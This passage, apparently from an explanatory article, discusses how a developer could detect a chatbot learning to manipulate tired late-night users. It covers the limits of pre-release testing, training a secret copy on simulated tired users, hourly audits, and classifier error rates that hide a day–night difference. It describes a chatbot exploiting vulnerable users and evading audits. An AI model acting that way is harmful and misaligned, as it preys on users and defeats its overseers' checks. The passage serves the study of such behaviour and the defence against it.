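This approach can give false reassurance. A chatbot that wasn't trained with simulated tired users had no chance to learn how to exploit them, so it may pass the test and then learn to do so from real users' feedback after release. Repeated testing can also become a form of training if the developer keeps whichever version scores best. To find out what the chatbot might learn, the developer could train a separate copy on simulated tired users and never release it. Williams and colleagues built their manipulative models for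 a similar purpose, to study how such behaviour arises. This would require an additional training run, and the developer would have to keep the copy secure, since it might be good at manipulating people.

The last option is to skip simulation and audit the real chatbot by hour. The simplest check is to send it identical messages at 2 p.m. and 1 a.m. and compare the replies. This takes little work, and differences in who uses the chatbot at each hour can't affect the result. But it would miss a chatbot that responds differently in long sessions or because of what it knows about a particular customer.

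Auditors can catch more by examining real conversations, but by then customers have already been exposed to any manipulation. Auditors would also need a reliable way to recognise it. The best programs that Jiang and colleagues trained identified exploitative sales pushes with 79% accuracy. These programs did worse on vulnerabilities missing from their training data, and tiredness was not one of the four vulnerabilities in the study.

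Such errors make a difference between day and night look smaller. If a program is right 79% of the time about both exploitative and innocent replies, then

share flagged = 21% + 0.58 × true share

A true rise from 5% by day to 10% at night would appear as a rise from 23.9% to 26.8%. An auditor would need about 3,500 conversations from each period for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 430 if the program never made mistakes. The audit also reduces privacy, because people tell chatbots things at night that they may not want an auditor to read.
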